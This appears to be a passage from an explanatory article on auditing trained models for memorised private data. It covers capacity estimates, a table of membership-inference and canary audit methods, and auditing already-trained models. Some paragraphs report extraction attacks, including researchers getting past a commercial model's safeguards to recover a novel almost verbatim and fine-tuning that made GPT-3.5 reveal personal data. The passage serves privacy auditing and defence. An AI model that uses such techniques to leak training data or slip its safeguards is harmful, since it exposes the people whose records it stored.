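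In the same year, John Morris and colleagues estimated how much a language model can memorise in total. They trained models on random strings, which have no pattern to learn, so any improvement over chance had to come from memory. The entropy of the strings, H(X), is known exactly, and subtracting the model's total loss on them gives a lower bound on how much it has stored. If a million strings of 100 random bits have a total loss of 70 million bits, the model has stored at least 30 million bits about them. This is the Barber–Agakov bound with the trained model as the decoder.

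The estimated capacity was about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-type models, so a model with a billion parameters could hold about 450 megabytes. This is an upper limit for the whole model and doesn't show which records it has stored. A model far too small to store its whole training set can still store an individual record, such as one patient's letter.

Extraction attacks give the most direct evidence. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 distinct verbatim passages of its training data. In early 2026 Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues tested four commercial models with well-known books. After they bypassed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's safeguards, it reproduced more than 90% of the first Harry Potter novel almost verbatim, whereas GPT-4.1 reproduced only about 4%. A famous book appears many times in web data, so these figures greatly overstate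 the risk to a text that appears once. But the results show that safeguards can hide memorised text without removing it.

### Secrets that return after fine-tuning

A model that does not reveal a secret can also start to do so after more training. In 2023 Xiaoyi Chen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on a very small set of personal details. The model had previously resisted attempts to extract personal information from its original training data, but after fine-tuning it revealed a substantial share of that information, including details about people who were not in the small set.

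The data processing inequality implies that further training on unrelated data cannot create information about the old records. Any such information that attacks recover after fine-tuning must already have been in the weights when the earlier attacks failed, in a form that ordinary queries did not reach. An audit that uses only queries therefore measures how easily someone can extract the information from the model in its present state. That may be the relevant measure for a company that offers its model only through a website and does not let customers fine-tune it. A hospital that publishes its weights has to assume that strangers will train the network further, so its auditors should repeat their attacks on fine-tuned copies.

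### Direct attacks and layer estimates compared

| Method | Access | Cost | What a positive result proves | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer estimate (MINE) | Activations for any inputs | One small critic | The layer keeps information about its current input | Whether the input was in the training set |
| LiRA | Outputs, similar data | Up to hundreds of models | Named records are very likely members | Records that a better attack would find |
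| InfoRMIA on tokens | Token probabilities | One or more reference models | Particular tokens are unusually familiar | Secrets in places the auditor did not think to check |
| One-run canary audit | Control of the training data | One training run | ε is at least a stated value, with stated confidence | Real records that are more exposed than the canaries |
| Extraction | Queries | The price of the queries | A particular text is recoverable | Anything the chosen queries fail to bring out |

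The layer estimate and extraction take the least compute, but the layer estimate is the only method in the table that does not test for training records. An auditor can fix this by applying the critic to the coin flips of a canary audit. That would require the same access and the same training run as the audit by Steinke and colleagues, which already gives a bound on ε from its count of correct guesses.

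None of the direct methods proves that a model is safe, because a better attack might succeed where another failed. Mitchell and colleagues call a reassuring audit necessary but often insufficient, and they also recommend private training.

### Models that have already finished training

Canary audits cannot be run on a model that has already been trained, because the canaries must be randomly included or excluded during training. LiRA and InfoRMIA still work if the auditor can train reference models on similar data. To measure error rates, however, the auditor also needs records known to be members and comparable records known not to be. The company that trained the model has this information, but an outside auditor usually does not and may use newer records as non-members. Differences in topic or date can then be mistaken for memorization, as Braun's tests on language models showed.

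*Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) addresses auditing without any new run. Existing theory already covers much of one common case. Suppose the hospital had 10,000 scans and randomly set each one aside for testing with a probability of 20%. This is equivalent to flipping a biased coin for each scan. A general form of Steinke and colleagues' theorem allows biased coins, so the hospital could guess which scans the network trained on and convert its success into a lower bound on ε. At ε = 0 it would be right 80% of the time by always answering "in", so only accuracy beyond that would count as evidence of a leak. This works only if the hospital has not used the test scans for anything else, such as choosing between versions of the network, because otherwise the network would depend on them too.

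An outsider without a list of members or a random split can still try to extract training data from the model. A single verbatim match between a language model's output and a document that was never public is strong evidence that the model trained on it. An X-ray classifier returns only a diagnosis, so an outsider has little to extract and depends on the hospital for the list of scans.
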